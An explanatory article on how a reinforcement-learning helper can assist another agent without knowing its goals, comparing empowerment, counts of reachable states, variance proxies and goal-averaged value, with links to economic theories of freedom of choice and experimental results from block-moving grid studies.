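# Measuring another agent's options by choice counts, reachable states and attainable goals, to help it without knowing its rewards

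## Helping an agent whose goals are unknown

A machine that works alongside people or other machines often does not know what they are trying to do. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical reward by trial and error, several groups of researchers have studied how such a machine can still help by leaving the other agent with many possible futures. It may hold a door open, clear a hallway, or keep out of the way so that the other agent can go where it wants. Training a machine to do this requires a numerical measure of the other agent's options. The standard measure is empowerment, a quantity from information theory that measures how much influence an agent's actions can have on what happens next. Empowerment is hard to compute, especially for another agent, so much of the research uses quantities that are easier to compute.

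The agent in training is the helper, and the agent it serves is the recipient (some papers write "leader"). The usual way to help a recipient is to find out what it wants. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In an assistance game, the helper starts out uncertain about the recipient's reward function and learns about it while the two act together. Both approaches depend on correct inference. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when the inference is wrong, using a simulated person in the middle of a grid with a block on each of the person's four sides. Only the helper could move the blocks, and it did not know the person's destination. One version of the helper assigned a probability to each of two candidate destinations and updated both probabilities after every move. The person reached the goal in every trial when the real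 destination was one of the two, and in 55% of trials when it was not. In the failed trials, the helper had put a block on the real destination. The person then waited beside it, which gave the helper no new information, and the trial ran out of time.

A helper that instead raised the person's empowerment, with no list of destinations, succeeded in every trial. It was slower, as the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the helper inferred the goal from the correct list. Inference is therefore the better method unless nobody can write down a short, correct list of goals, which is when ignoring goals becomes useful.

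A method that ignores the recipient's actual goal can still rely on assumptions about it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes a robot that neither knows nor forms beliefs about what the people around it currently want. The robot still needs a model of how a person would behave under each of many possible goals.

### States, policies and games

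A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, including where the helper and the recipient stand and which doors are open. At each step an agent picks an action, and its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to what happens. Agents usually discount future rewards. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35. The value function gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect from each state under a given policy. The optimal value is the most that any policy could achieve.

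With one agent, this is a Markov decision process, called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. In a Markov game, several agents act at the same time, the next state depends on all their actions, and each agent has its own reward function.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) model helping as a two-agent Markov game in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. The recipient follows its own policy and collects its own reward. The helper sees the states change but not the reward, and it trains on an estimate of how much choice the recipient has. Franzmeyer et al. then judge the helper by the reward the recipient actually collected. The approach therefore depends on the choice estimate being a decent guide to that reward.

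### Empowerment

Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome. For a random variable $X$ it is $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, four equally likely outcomes have 2, and a certain outcome has none. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once you know $Y$. The mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

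Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 by applying mutual information to an agent's actions and their results. In the form that Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, set out, one takes a sequence $A^n$ of $n$ actions, fixed in advance and carried out without looking, and the state $S_{t+n}$ in which the agent then finds itself. Empowerment in state $s$ over the horizon $n$ is

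$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{\omega}\; I(A^n;\, S_{t+n} \mid s),$$

where $\omega$ ranges over every way of assigning probabilities to the action sequences. If all sequences lead to the same place, empowerment is zero. It is also zero if the agent ends up somewhere at random whatever it does, since the outcome then varies a great deal but the actions tell you nothing about it.

The maximising $\omega$, or probing distribution, is used only to score the state and is not a forecast of the agent's behaviour, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. Some researchers drop the maximisation and compute the mutual information under the policy the recipient actually follows. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a quantity of this kind, called effective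 empowerment. The "resulting state" can also be limited to part of the environment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) keeps the definition above but adds a sensor, a filter that selects the components of the state the agent is trying to control.

When nothing in the environment is random, each action sequence leads to exactly one final state, so $H(S_{t+n} \mid A^n)$ is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the final state. That entropy is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in $n$ steps.

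In a simple example, the recipient stands in cell 3 of a corridor of six cells, numbered 1 to 6 from the left. At each step it can move left, stay, or move right, and a blocked move leaves it in place. The helper controls a door between cells 4 and 5.

Over two steps the recipient has nine action sequences. With the door shut, they end in cells 1, 2, 3 and 4, so two-step empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. With the door open, moving right twice reaches cell 5, so empowerment rises to $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. A helper that maximises the recipient's two-step empowerment will open the door.

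The helper's choice depends on how far ahead it looks. After one step the recipient can be in cell 2, 3 or 4 whether the door is open or closed, which gives $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits in both cases, so a helper that looks only one step ahead has no reason to touch the door.

The maximisation also matters, though less. With the door open, three of the nine sequences end in cell 3 and only one ends in cell 5. A recipient that picked among the nine uniformly at random would generate 2.20 bits. The probing distribution reaches 2.32 bits because it gives more weight to the rarer endings, so that each of the five cells has a probability of one fifth.

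### Why it is costly

One can count the cells in a corridor by hand, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Salge and colleagues describe the maze where empowerment was first tested. The agent there has five actions, so it has $5^n$ possible sequences of $n$ steps, which is 3,125 for five steps and almost ten million for ten.

Counting is also not enough when moves can fail or other agents add noise. The standard method then is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. It measures how far each sequence's distribution of outcomes is from the average over all sequences, shifts probability towards the sequences furthest from that average, recomputes the average, and repeats until the result stops changing. This gives the empowerment of only one state, and a helper passes through a great many states during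 training. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) rejects the algorithm for live use on a robot, because in continuous environments each of these quantities has to be estimated by sampling. Researchers now choose between three approaches. Blahut–Arimoto gives exact calculations in small discrete environments, variational methods optimise a lower bound on the mutual information, and contrastive methods train a network to distinguish futures that followed an action from futures that did not.

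A helper also faces a difficulty that faster computers would not remove. The maximisation covers sequences of actions that the recipient never carries out. To know where those would have led, the helper needs the recipient's full list of actions and a model or simulator of the environment in which to try them. Franzmeyer and colleagues consider this requirement disqualifying because they want a helper that learns only by watching. Such a helper sees only what the recipient does under its own policy.

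The stand-ins for the recipient's unknown reward fall into three families. The simplest is the number of states the recipient could be in after $n$ steps, which Franzmeyer and colleagues call discrete choice. The second uses the entropy of either the recipient's future state (entropic choice) or its next action (immediate choice). The third is an agent's expected attainable value, which averages how well it could do across a distribution of possible goals and doesn't require knowing which goal is the real one.

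### Why more options should help at all

If the helper adds an option, removes none and changes nothing else, a recipient that always chooses optimally cannot end up worse off, whatever it wants. This is because the optimal value of a state is a maximum over policies, and enlarging the set of policies cannot lower the maximum. The corridor door is an example.

A helper can rarely give an agent some options without withholding others, and then needs a reason to think that the larger set of options is more likely to serve the agent's unknown goals. Researchers have relied on a theorem from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) to make this argument. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved it while studying a different question, whether capable AI systems would tend to gather power for themselves. They examined which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions an agent might have.

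For example, an agent might reach a fork in a path where the left branch leads to room A and the right branch leads to a hall from which it can settle in room B or room C. The agent cares only about which room it ends up in. Any three different rewards can be assigned to the rooms in six ways. Going left is optimal in the two where room A has the highest reward, and going right is optimal in the other four.

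Turner and colleagues proved a general version that compares two actions, $a$ and $a'$, in the same state. It requires two conditions. First, the futures open after $a$ must contain a copy of those open after $a'$, so that swapping states in pairs turns every pattern of visits available after $a'$ into one available after $a$. In the fork, swapping A with B does this. Second, the agent must be able to enter either set of states only by taking $a$ or $a'$, or an action with the same effect, in that state. If both conditions hold, $a$ is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as $a'$ is, at every discount factor. The proof pairs reward functions. Whenever one makes $a'$ strictly better, the swap produces another that makes $a$ strictly better, so the rearrangements that favor $a'$ can't outnumber those that favor $a$.

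The paper describes these symmetries as hard to satisfy. Its second theorem covers many more environments. It applies to agents that care only about their long-run average reward, and it requires comparing only the states or cycles in which the agent could settle for good. One consequence is that in Pac-Man, for most reward functions, an optimal player avoids dying immediately, because the "game over" screen is a single state with no way out. The first theorem guarantees only a tie or a majority, meaning at least half of the rearrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three-quarters in a toy environment and shows that more symmetries make the tendency stronger.

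Franzmeyer and colleagues apply the result to helping another agent. If keeping options open serves most goals, then a helper that knows nothing about the recipient's goal is most likely to be useful if it provides options. They add that this does not guarantee a benefit to any particular recipient, but that caveat understates the gap in the argument. Extending the theorem to helpers is plausible but unproven, because the theorem compares an agent's own actions and assumes that the agent then behaves optimally. A helper acts on someone else's behalf, for example by choosing which door to open, and the recipient may be a person who hesitates or gets lost.

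"Most" here refers to a count that weights every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues note that some rearrangements may be likelier than others in practice, and for human goals the differences are surely large. Suppose room A is the kitchen and rooms B and C are broom cupboards. Going right is still better under four of the six rearrangements, but a helper that can open only one branch, and opens the right-hand one because of that count, shuts a hungry person out of the kitchen. A helper with no information about what people want can reasonably act on the count, but it is very weak evidence of what this particular person wants.

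*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a second theoretical argument, which allows for imperfect recipients. It assumes that the person is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones, that reward functions are spread evenly over all the states, and that every state is reachable. For a long enough horizon, effective empowerment then gives a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. Because this average is taken over all those reward functions, the bound still doesn't guarantee a benefit for one person's actual goal.

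Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case in which the helper fails the person on every possible goal, and therefore also on average. The person has four possible goals and three steps to act in. The helper can enable either the controls that lead to the goals or a board of seven switches that do nothing except change position. Their version of empowerment counts whole paths through the states instead of end points. With the goal controls enabled, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 distinguishable paths, or 3.70 bits. With the switchboard enabled, the person can flip one of seven switches or none at each step, which makes $8^3 = 512$ paths, or 9 bits. A helper that maximises empowerment therefore enables the switchboard, and the person can no longer reach any of the four goals.

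## Deciding what counts as an option

The switchboard scored higher than the goal controls only because each switch position counted as a separate outcome. If the state description left out the switches, all 512 paths would count as one outcome, worth 0 bits, and the helper would enable the goal controls. Someone has to decide which differences between futures matter before computing any of these measures.

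Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for a person whose goal it does not know. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. Opening B and C raises the person's empowerment, but also opening A and D adds nothing. Ignoring the option of staying put, having two places to go gives the person 1 bit of empowerment. A robot that counted open doors would instead calculate $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

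Whether the person fits through door A is a physical fact that a good simulator would include. Treating doors C and D as one option is a judgement about what the person cares about. It is correct if they care only about the destination, but wrong if the route through D passes a garden they like to see.

### How irrelevant detail changes the score

Suppose the room behind door B contains a dial with ten positions. The recipient can set it to any of them, and nobody cares which. When doors B and C are open, we can describe the outcome by the recipient's room alone or by both the room and the dial's position.

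| Measure | Room only | Room and dial |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reachable outcomes | 2 | 11 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 3.46 bits |
| Entropy of the outcome, if the recipient picks a room by coin toss and a dial position at random | 1 bit | 2.66 bits |

Counting each dial position as a separate option gives the recipient nothing new, but it can reverse a helper's decision. Suppose the helper can open either door B, which leads to a room with a ten-position dial, or a pair of doors to two other rooms. A helper that counts only rooms will open the pair, which adds two options rather than one, but if it also counts dial positions, it will open door B, which adds ten rather than two.

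Averaging over goals does not remove the problem if every outcome is an equally likely goal. If the goals are the three rooms, opening B serves one goal in three, but if each dial position is a separate goal, it serves ten in twelve. A uniform distribution therefore favours whichever part of the environment the designer described in most detail.

The states of a continuous environment have no natural count, so Du and colleagues use the variance of a sample of final states instead. This makes the score depend on units. Recording a position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000, enough to make an angle or a speed negligible in the same total.

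Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a goal as a set of states, any of which would satisfy the person. They decided against using single final states because these seemed too specific for complex environments with several agents and hidden information, and because the list of goals would change in undesirable ways whenever someone refined the model of the world. Adding the dial is one such refinement. If the goal is to be in room B, the refined model replaces one state with a set of ten, but the number of goals and the share of them that opening B serves stay the same.

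Heitzig and Potham add two conditions. No state in a goal may be reachable from another state in the same goal, so that the person can fulfil the goal only once and its value is the probability of fulfilling it. Every possible course of events must also fulfil at least one goal. Any division of all the final states into non-overlapping groups meets both conditions, even one that gives each dial position its own group. Defining goals as sets therefore lets a designer ignore detail, but the designer still has to decide which detail to ignore. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the sets from the goals that language models represent, without data on the particular person. The sets would then reflect the distinctions people commonly put into words, which seems a sensible default.

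### Ranking sets of options by size

Economists met the same problem when they tried to rank sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

- Any two sets with one option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
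- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

The only transitive ranking that satisfies all three is by number of options, which Pattanaik and Xu call a "naive principle". *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) gives the full proof, which starts from single options. Since $\{w\}$ ties with $\{y\}$, adding $x$ to both shows that $\{w,x\}$ ties with $\{x,y\}$. Since $\{x\}$ ties with $\{z\}$, adding $y$ to both shows that $\{x,y\}$ ties with $\{y,z\}$. So $\{w,x\}$ ties with $\{y,z\}$, and repeating the argument gives a tie between any two sets of equal size. A larger set always ranks above a smaller one, because it contains a subset that is the same size as the smaller set and ties with it, and each further option adds freedom.

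Discrete choice applies this ranking to reachable states, so objections to the ranking also apply to discrete choice. Amartya Sen rejected the idea that any two single options offer equal freedom. He found it absurd to say that someone allowed only to hop home from the office on one leg is as free as someone allowed only to walk. By the same reasoning, permission to hop adds nothing for someone who can already walk.

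Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had tried to value options without relying on the agent's own preferences. They call an option significant if at least one reasonable person in the agent's position would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. Adding a significant option should increase freedom, and adding an insignificant one should leave it unchanged. They proved that if all reasonable people prefer one option to another, these two principles contradict the rule that every single option offers the same freedom. Suppose all reasonable people prefer walking to hopping. Having both options then offers more freedom than hopping alone, but the same freedom as walking alone. Walking alone must therefore offer more freedom than hopping alone, which contradicts the rule.

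The obvious step is to give up the tie. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) shows that each option can then have its own positive weight, with sets ranked by total weight. An option that involves starvation could get a very small weight. But the two remaining axioms place no limit on the weights, so the permitted rankings all agree only when comparing a set with a part of itself. This covers the case where a helper adds an option without removing any, which was not in dispute.

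Counting near-duplicates as separate options overstates choice, even when every option is worth having. With Du and colleagues' doors, D alone ties with B alone. Adding C to each makes C and D tie with B and C, although C and D lead to one place and B and C lead to two. Pattanaik and Xu conceded, in a passage that Klemisch-Ahlert quotes, that the axiom about adding a common option does not account for how similar the options are. Counting places instead of doors solves this case, but two adjoining spots in the same room would still count as two places.

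Klemisch-Ahlert proposes treating options as points in space and using their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. A new option adds freedom if and only if it lies outside the hull. Under this rule, a recipient who can reach the four corners of a room gains no freedom from being able to reach the middle, even if the food is there. The rule handles near-duplicates well but is otherwise a poor guide to what a recipient wants.

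### Measuring freedom by the choices people make

Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, measures freedom by the entropy of the proportions in which people actually choose each option. The popular vote for US president had an entropy of 1.87 bits in 1860, when four candidates split it, and 0.98 bits in 1964, when Lyndon Johnson won by a wide margin. Entropic choice applies the same formula to a recipient's future states, and immediate choice applies it to the recipient's next actions.

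Suppes considers the objection that a free and serious campaign may end in a 90% to 10% result, which scores only 0.47 bits. He replies that a free process would rarely produce a lopsided result, and that results provide better data than campaigns do. This may hold for contested elections, but it is much less convincing for one person who walks to the kitchen every morning when other rooms are also open.

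The measure also depends on how one groups the options. Ken Binmore asked Suppes about an election between two politically identical candidates, where an even split would score 1 bit even though the voters had no real choice. In response, Suppes lists the $m$ yes-or-no properties that matter to voters, sorts the candidates into the $2^m$ possible types, and computes the entropy over types. The two candidates belong to the same type, so the election scores 0 bits.

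He then proposes weighting the types, since a candidate's foreign policy matters more to most voters than the budget for national parks. His formula is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 (p_i\, t\, w_i)$, where $t$ is the number of types, $p_i$ is the share of votes for type $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. As written, the formula applies the weights backwards. With two types weighted 0.9 and 0.1, a unanimous vote for the heavily weighted type scores −0.85 and a unanimous vote for the other scores 2.32.

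The choice of categories also affects the results Suppes gets from market data. He estimates the average uncertainty about a buyer's next purchase, given the previous one, at 1.85 bits for soft drinks and 1.84 bits for cars in the United States. The soft-drink data distinguish eight brands, while the car data have four categories, one of which contains every foreign make. Separating those makes would very probably have raised the figure for cars without changing what anyone could buy.

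### Options for a future self

David Kreps and Kenneth Arrow start from a reason for wanting options at all, which is that people do not know what they will want later. In Kreps's model, as Barberà and colleagues present it, an agent first picks a set $A$ and later picks one option from it, after learning its own preferences. The value of the set is

$$V(A) = \sum_s p(s)\, \max_{x \in A} u(x, s),$$

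where $p(s)$ is the probability of the future preferences $s$ and $u(x,s)$ is how good option $x$ is under them. Expected attainable value has the same form, with possible goals in place of future preferences and the best the agent can achieve in place of the best item in the set.

In the earlier choice between a kitchen and two broom cupboards, suppose the person will be hungry with probability 0.9 and will need a broom with probability 0.1, and that meeting either need is worth 1. The kitchen is then worth 0.9 and the two cupboards together are worth 0.1. The formula accounts for what an option is worth, as Sen wanted, and the second cupboard adds nothing because a duplicate cannot raise a maximum.

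But someone has to supply the probabilities, and Kreps's theorem does little to narrow them down. He proved that a ranking of sets fits the formula, for some preferences and probabilities, if it meets two conditions. A set must never be worse than any of its subsets, and if adding a group of options to a set makes no difference, adding that group must still make no difference after the set has grown. Ranking sets by size meets both conditions. If each option is the only thing wanted in one of several equally likely futures, $V(A)$ is the number of options in $A$ divided by the total number. So counting options amounts to assuming a uniform distribution over very narrow goals.

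Duplicates regain some value when options can fail. Barberà and Grodal, whose model the survey also covers, consider an agent that knows its preferences but not which of its options will remain available, like a diner who books a restaurant without knowing which dishes will be sold out. If doors C and D each jam one time in ten, independently, a person who can try both gets through with probability 0.99, compared with 0.9 for a person who can try only C.

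### Where the economic models stop

Most of this literature takes the option set as given and assumes that an agent gets any option in it by choosing it. A helper can't assume this, because a recipient in a Markov game chooses its action but not the result. Kaushik Basu raised this difficulty for markets. If a consumer's purchases affect prices, a bundle that looks affordable may become unaffordable when the consumer switches to it. In 2001 Barberà and colleagues knew of no published work on how to define a player's option set in a game.

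These models also largely leave out time. Kreps's basic model has two periods, but each step a recipient takes changes what it can reach next, and a room ten steps away is not as good as one next door. The models also don't include a helper who might be the reason an option is unavailable. Barberà and colleagues describe someone who cannot become a football player, either because the state bars black players or because of a physical handicap. The option set is the same in both cases, though one can argue that the ban takes away more freedom. Likewise, a measure of the recipient's current options gives the same score whether the helper locked a door or the door rusted shut.

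### Practical choices

The simplest precaution is to measure only the recipient's own state, such as its position. This leaves the dial and the switchboard out of the count. In their grid experiment, Du and colleagues instead counted distinct combinations of the person's and the blocks' positions. Since only the helper could move the blocks, including them either added nothing or credited the person with changes the helper had made. But measuring position alone leaves out anything people care about besides where they end up, so a helper trained on this measure would have no reason to keep a light switch within reach.

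A designer can include more of the environment in the state and merge outcomes that are equivalent for the recipient, as Suppes does with his types. Leaving out a property assumes that the recipient does not care about it. Merging outcomes reached by different routes also assumes that the recipient has no use for a spare route.

Weighting goals by plausibility makes the assumptions about values explicit, and it is the only one of these choices that distinguishes a kitchen from a broom cupboard. It suits people with ordinary wants better than people with unusual ones, because closing off a goal with a weight near zero barely reduces the helper's measure of a person's options. The weights can come from what people in general want, so the helper doesn't have to infer what this person wants now. But the more weight a designer puts on a few goals, the more the method resembles the short list of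 destinations that led Du and colleagues' goal-inferring helper to put a block on the person's actual destination.

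## Counting the states another agent can reach

Once a designer has settled which differences between states matter, the simplest measure is a count. Franzmeyer and colleagues define the recipient's discrete choice in state $s$ as the number of states it could be in after $n$ steps,

$$DC^n(s) = \bigl|\{\, s' : P(S_{t+n} = s' \mid s, \pi) > 0 \,\}\bigr|,$$

where $\pi$ is the recipient's own policy. A state that the recipient reaches half the time and a state that it reaches once in a million attempts each add 1.

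The formula counts the states the recipient can be in after exactly $n$ steps, although the paper describes them as states reachable within $n$ steps. The two counts are equal if the recipient can stay put, as it can in the corridor and in the paper's grids. Without that option, a recipient starting in cell 3 with the door open would be in cell 1, 3 or 5 after two steps. The formula would give a count of 3, although the recipient could reach any of five cells within two steps.

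The count uses the recipient's own policy, so it includes only states reached through actions that the recipient sometimes takes. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume a recipient that favours better actions but gives every action some probability. The count then includes every state the recipient could reach, and in a deterministic environment the logarithm of the count equals empowerment. In such an environment, a recipient that always took the same action in the same state would have a discrete choice of 1, whatever the helper did with the door.

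### Estimating the count by watching

As *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out, this count is simpler to compute than empowerment because it depends on the other agent's states and not on its actions. A helper can therefore estimate it just by watching. In small environments with discrete states, Franzmeyer and colleagues use this procedure:

1. The helper records every transition it sees, along with its own position at the time.
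2. For each of its own positions, it builds a matrix $T$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of recorded moves out of state $i$ that ended in state $j$.
3. It writes the current state as a row of zeros with a single 1, and multiplies this row by $T$ a total of $n$ times. The result is the estimated probability of each state after $n$ steps.
4. It counts the entries that are not zero.

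In the corridor, suppose the door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch, and the recipient picks among its three moves at random. The helper then has one matrix for standing on the switch and one for standing elsewhere. From cell 3, the first multiplication gives $(0, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0, 0)$ with either matrix. The second gives

$$\text{door open: } \left(\tfrac19, \tfrac29, \tfrac39, \tfrac29, \tfrac19, 0\right) \qquad \text{door shut: } \left(\tfrac19, \tfrac29, \tfrac39, \tfrac39, 0, 0\right).$$

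The one-step count is 3 whether the door is open or shut, while the two-step count is 5 with it open and 4 with it shut. Again, only the longer horizon gives the helper a reason to open the door. The door affects the one-step count only when the recipient is right beside it. In cell 4, that count is 3 with the door open and 2 with it shut.

Using a single matrix for all $n$ steps assumes that the helper stays where it is. This keeps the calculation short and stops the helper from raising the score by moving around, which it could otherwise do because the full state includes the helper's position. But the count then ignores the helper's later moves. If the helper steps off the switch as the recipient moves from cell 3 to cell 4, the door shuts before the recipient can go through, so the recipient can reach only four cells, though the helper counted five. If the helper is about to step onto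 the switch, it counts four cells when the recipient could reach five.

Training partly makes up for this, because the helper collects the score at every step and so can learn that walking to the switch leads to higher scores later. The assumption is a bigger problem when the recipient needs the helper to act twice. Suppose a corridor has two doors, each with its own switch, and the helper can stand on only one switch at a time. A count taken from in front of the first door would never include the cells beyond the second, even though the helper could let the recipient through by moving from one switch to the other.

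### How rare events and errors inflate the count

Discrete choice ignores how likely the recipient is to reach each state, as Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge, and this can leave the helper with no reason to act. Suppose the latch on the shut door gives way once in a thousand pushes. The recipient then reaches cell 5 in two steps with probability 1 in 9,000. The count is 5, the same as with the door open, so the helper gains nothing by opening it.

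One bad reading has the same effect. If the helper once mistakes cell 4 for cell 5 while the door is shut, it records a move through a closed door. Later observations shrink that entry in the matrix but never reduce it to zero. Repeated multiplication also spreads the mistake, so the false move to cell 5 can add cell 6 to a three-step count. The helper could ignore any transition rarer than, say, 1 in 100, but this would also remove a real fire exit that the recipient rarely uses.

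Early in training, the helper tends to undercount instead, because it has seen few transitions and misses states that the recipient could reach. The score then rises as the helper observes more transitions, even if the recipient's options stay the same.

In large environments, the matrix is too big and the watching takes too long to be practical. On a ten-by-ten grid the recipient has 100 positions, so each matrix has 10,000 entries, and the helper needs a separate matrix for each of its own 100 positions. Adding ten doors that can each be open or shut multiplies the number of states by 1,024, and a single matrix then has more than ten billion entries. Most of these entries are zero, but the helper has to watch for a long time to learn which ones are not.

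Counting distinct states is meaningless in a continuous space, because two measurements of an exact position almost never coincide. A thousand samples give about a thousand distinct states whether the recipient is crossing a field or moving around inside a cupboard. Rounding positions to squares on a floor plan makes the count meaningful again, but the count then depends on the size of the squares, and halving their sides multiplies it by about four.

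### Sampling futures in a simulator

In "Assistance via Empowerment", the method behind the block-moving helper, Du and colleagues instead gave the helper a simulator, where it can try out random actions for the person and see where they lead. They started from a sampling technique in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), who studied a single agent that moves and places blocks to increase its own empowerment. That agent had too many possible action sequences to try them all. For a similar block world, *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013) gives the number of sequences with 12 actions and 15 steps as $12^{15}$, or about 15 quadrillion.

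The technique draws $m$ action sequences at random, runs each one, and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. It works only in a deterministic environment, where an agent that has reached a state once can reach it again by repeating the same actions. A single visit therefore proves that the agent can choose to reach that state.

If a random sequence ends in state $s$ with probability $p(s)$, the chance of finding that state in $m$ draws is $1-(1-p(s))^m$, and the expected number of states found is

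$$\sum_s \left[\,1-(1-p(s))^m\,\right].$$

This sum is exact for independent draws, though Salge and colleagues call it an approximation, because expected values add up even when the events depend on one another. The estimate can only be too low, and how low depends on how evenly the sequences spread across the end states. With ten equally likely end states, 50 draws reach 9.9 of them on average. If one state has probability 91% and the other nine have 1% each, a case Salge and colleagues also tested, 50 draws reach an average of only 4.6 and 100 draws reach 6.7.

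The end states that few move sequences reach are often the distant ones, because reaching them takes many moves in the same direction. In a long corridor with three possible moves at each step, only one of the 59,049 ten-step sequences ends ten cells to the right. A thousand random sequences have less than a 2% chance of including it, so a helper that relies on them will usually miss that cell.

On their grid, Du and colleagues sample 1,000 trajectories and take the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. They call the result empowerment, which is a fair name on a deterministic grid, although sampling can underestimate the true value. The helper assumes only that the person can step into any free neighbouring cell, so its score reflects where random steps would lead, whereas Franzmeyer and colleagues' matrix reflects where the recipient has actually been going.

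The score enters the helper's reward as a bonus:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}.$$

$R_{\text{original}}$ covers matters unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets how much the person's options count against them.

### Variance in place of a count

In continuous spaces, Du and colleagues' bonus is the variance of the final states reached by simulating $N$ random sequences of $T$ actions each from the current state. This takes much less computation than empowerment and is fast enough to use while a person is playing.

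Variance measures how spread out the end states are, while the count measures how many there are. Suppose the recipient can reach cells 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in one corridor but only cells 1 and 9 in another, with the reachable cells in each corridor equally likely. The first corridor has a count of 5 and a variance of 2, and the second has a count of 2 and a variance of 16. A helper would therefore prefer the first corridor if it used the count and the second if it used the variance.

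The proxy also relies on two assumptions about noise, that it is the same everywhere and that it is small compared with the effect of the person's actions (a high signal-to-noise ratio). The reason is that the variance of the end state $S$ under random actions $A$ has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[S \mid A]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid A)\bigr].$$

The first part measures how much the actions change the average result, and the second is noise. Equal noise adds the same amount to every state's score, so it doesn't change the ranking, and small noise hardly matters. But if one place is much noisier than another, the proxy counts the noise as options. Suppose a person's actions contribute a variance of 1 in a calm place where noise adds 0.1, and nothing in a turbulent place where noise adds 4. The proxy gives the turbulent place a higher score, 4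 compared with 1.1, even though the person controls nothing there and true empowerment is zero.

A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper described a wheelchair that uses the proxy to "empower" its occupant. Jaywalking would score higher on the proxy than taking the pedestrian crossing, because jaywalking can end in many ways, while the crossing almost certainly leads to the other side of the street. Du and colleagues accept that the proxy is sensitive to noise that varies between states.

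The published algorithm also "flattens" the final states before taking the variance, pooling all the coordinates into a single list. Taken literally, this gives a high score to a person who cannot move, if their two coordinates differ. Someone stuck at (0, 10) produces the list 0, 10, 0, 10 and so on, which has a variance of 25, while someone who can reach (4, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 6) equally often gets a variance of only 0.67. Taking the variance of each coordinate separately and adding the results would avoid this.

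The first evidence for the proxy was a plot by Du and colleagues of its values for a simulated pendulum whose empowerment was already known. The proxy and empowerment both peaked when the pendulum stood upright, where a small push can send it either way, and both were fairly low when it had little energy. Du and colleagues left rigorous study of the proxy to later work. Reviewers had objected that the paper never compared the proxy with empowerment, and the published version tests both on the grid.

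### Freeing a trapped person

In the block-moving experiment, the person started either at the centre of the grid, shut in by blocks on all four sides, or in a corner, where two blocks were enough to trap them. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

The goal-inferring helpers worked from a list of either two candidate goals or every cell. For comparison, an "oracle" helper knew the goal from the start.

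| Helper | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers goal, short list with the true goal | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Infers goal, short list without the true goal | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Infers goal, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Count of end states | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Variance of end states | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |
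| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |

The helper with the long list did no better than the one with the wrong short list, even though the long list always contains the true goal. Being unsure of the goal was enough to make it put a block on the goal cell. This supports ignoring goals more strongly than the failure with a wrong list does alone, because it shows that a designer cannot fix the problem just by listing every possible goal.

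Du and colleagues left failed trials out of the average step counts, which makes the helpers that infer goals look better than they are. The average of 2.27 steps with the long list covers only the half of trials that succeeded.

Replacing the count with the variance lowered the success rate only slightly, but the person needed 40% more steps from the centre and 68% more from the corner. One in a hundred corner trials failed with this proxy. Du and colleagues attribute the failure to the proxy's inaccuracy, because a helper that misjudges the person's options can occasionally block the goal.

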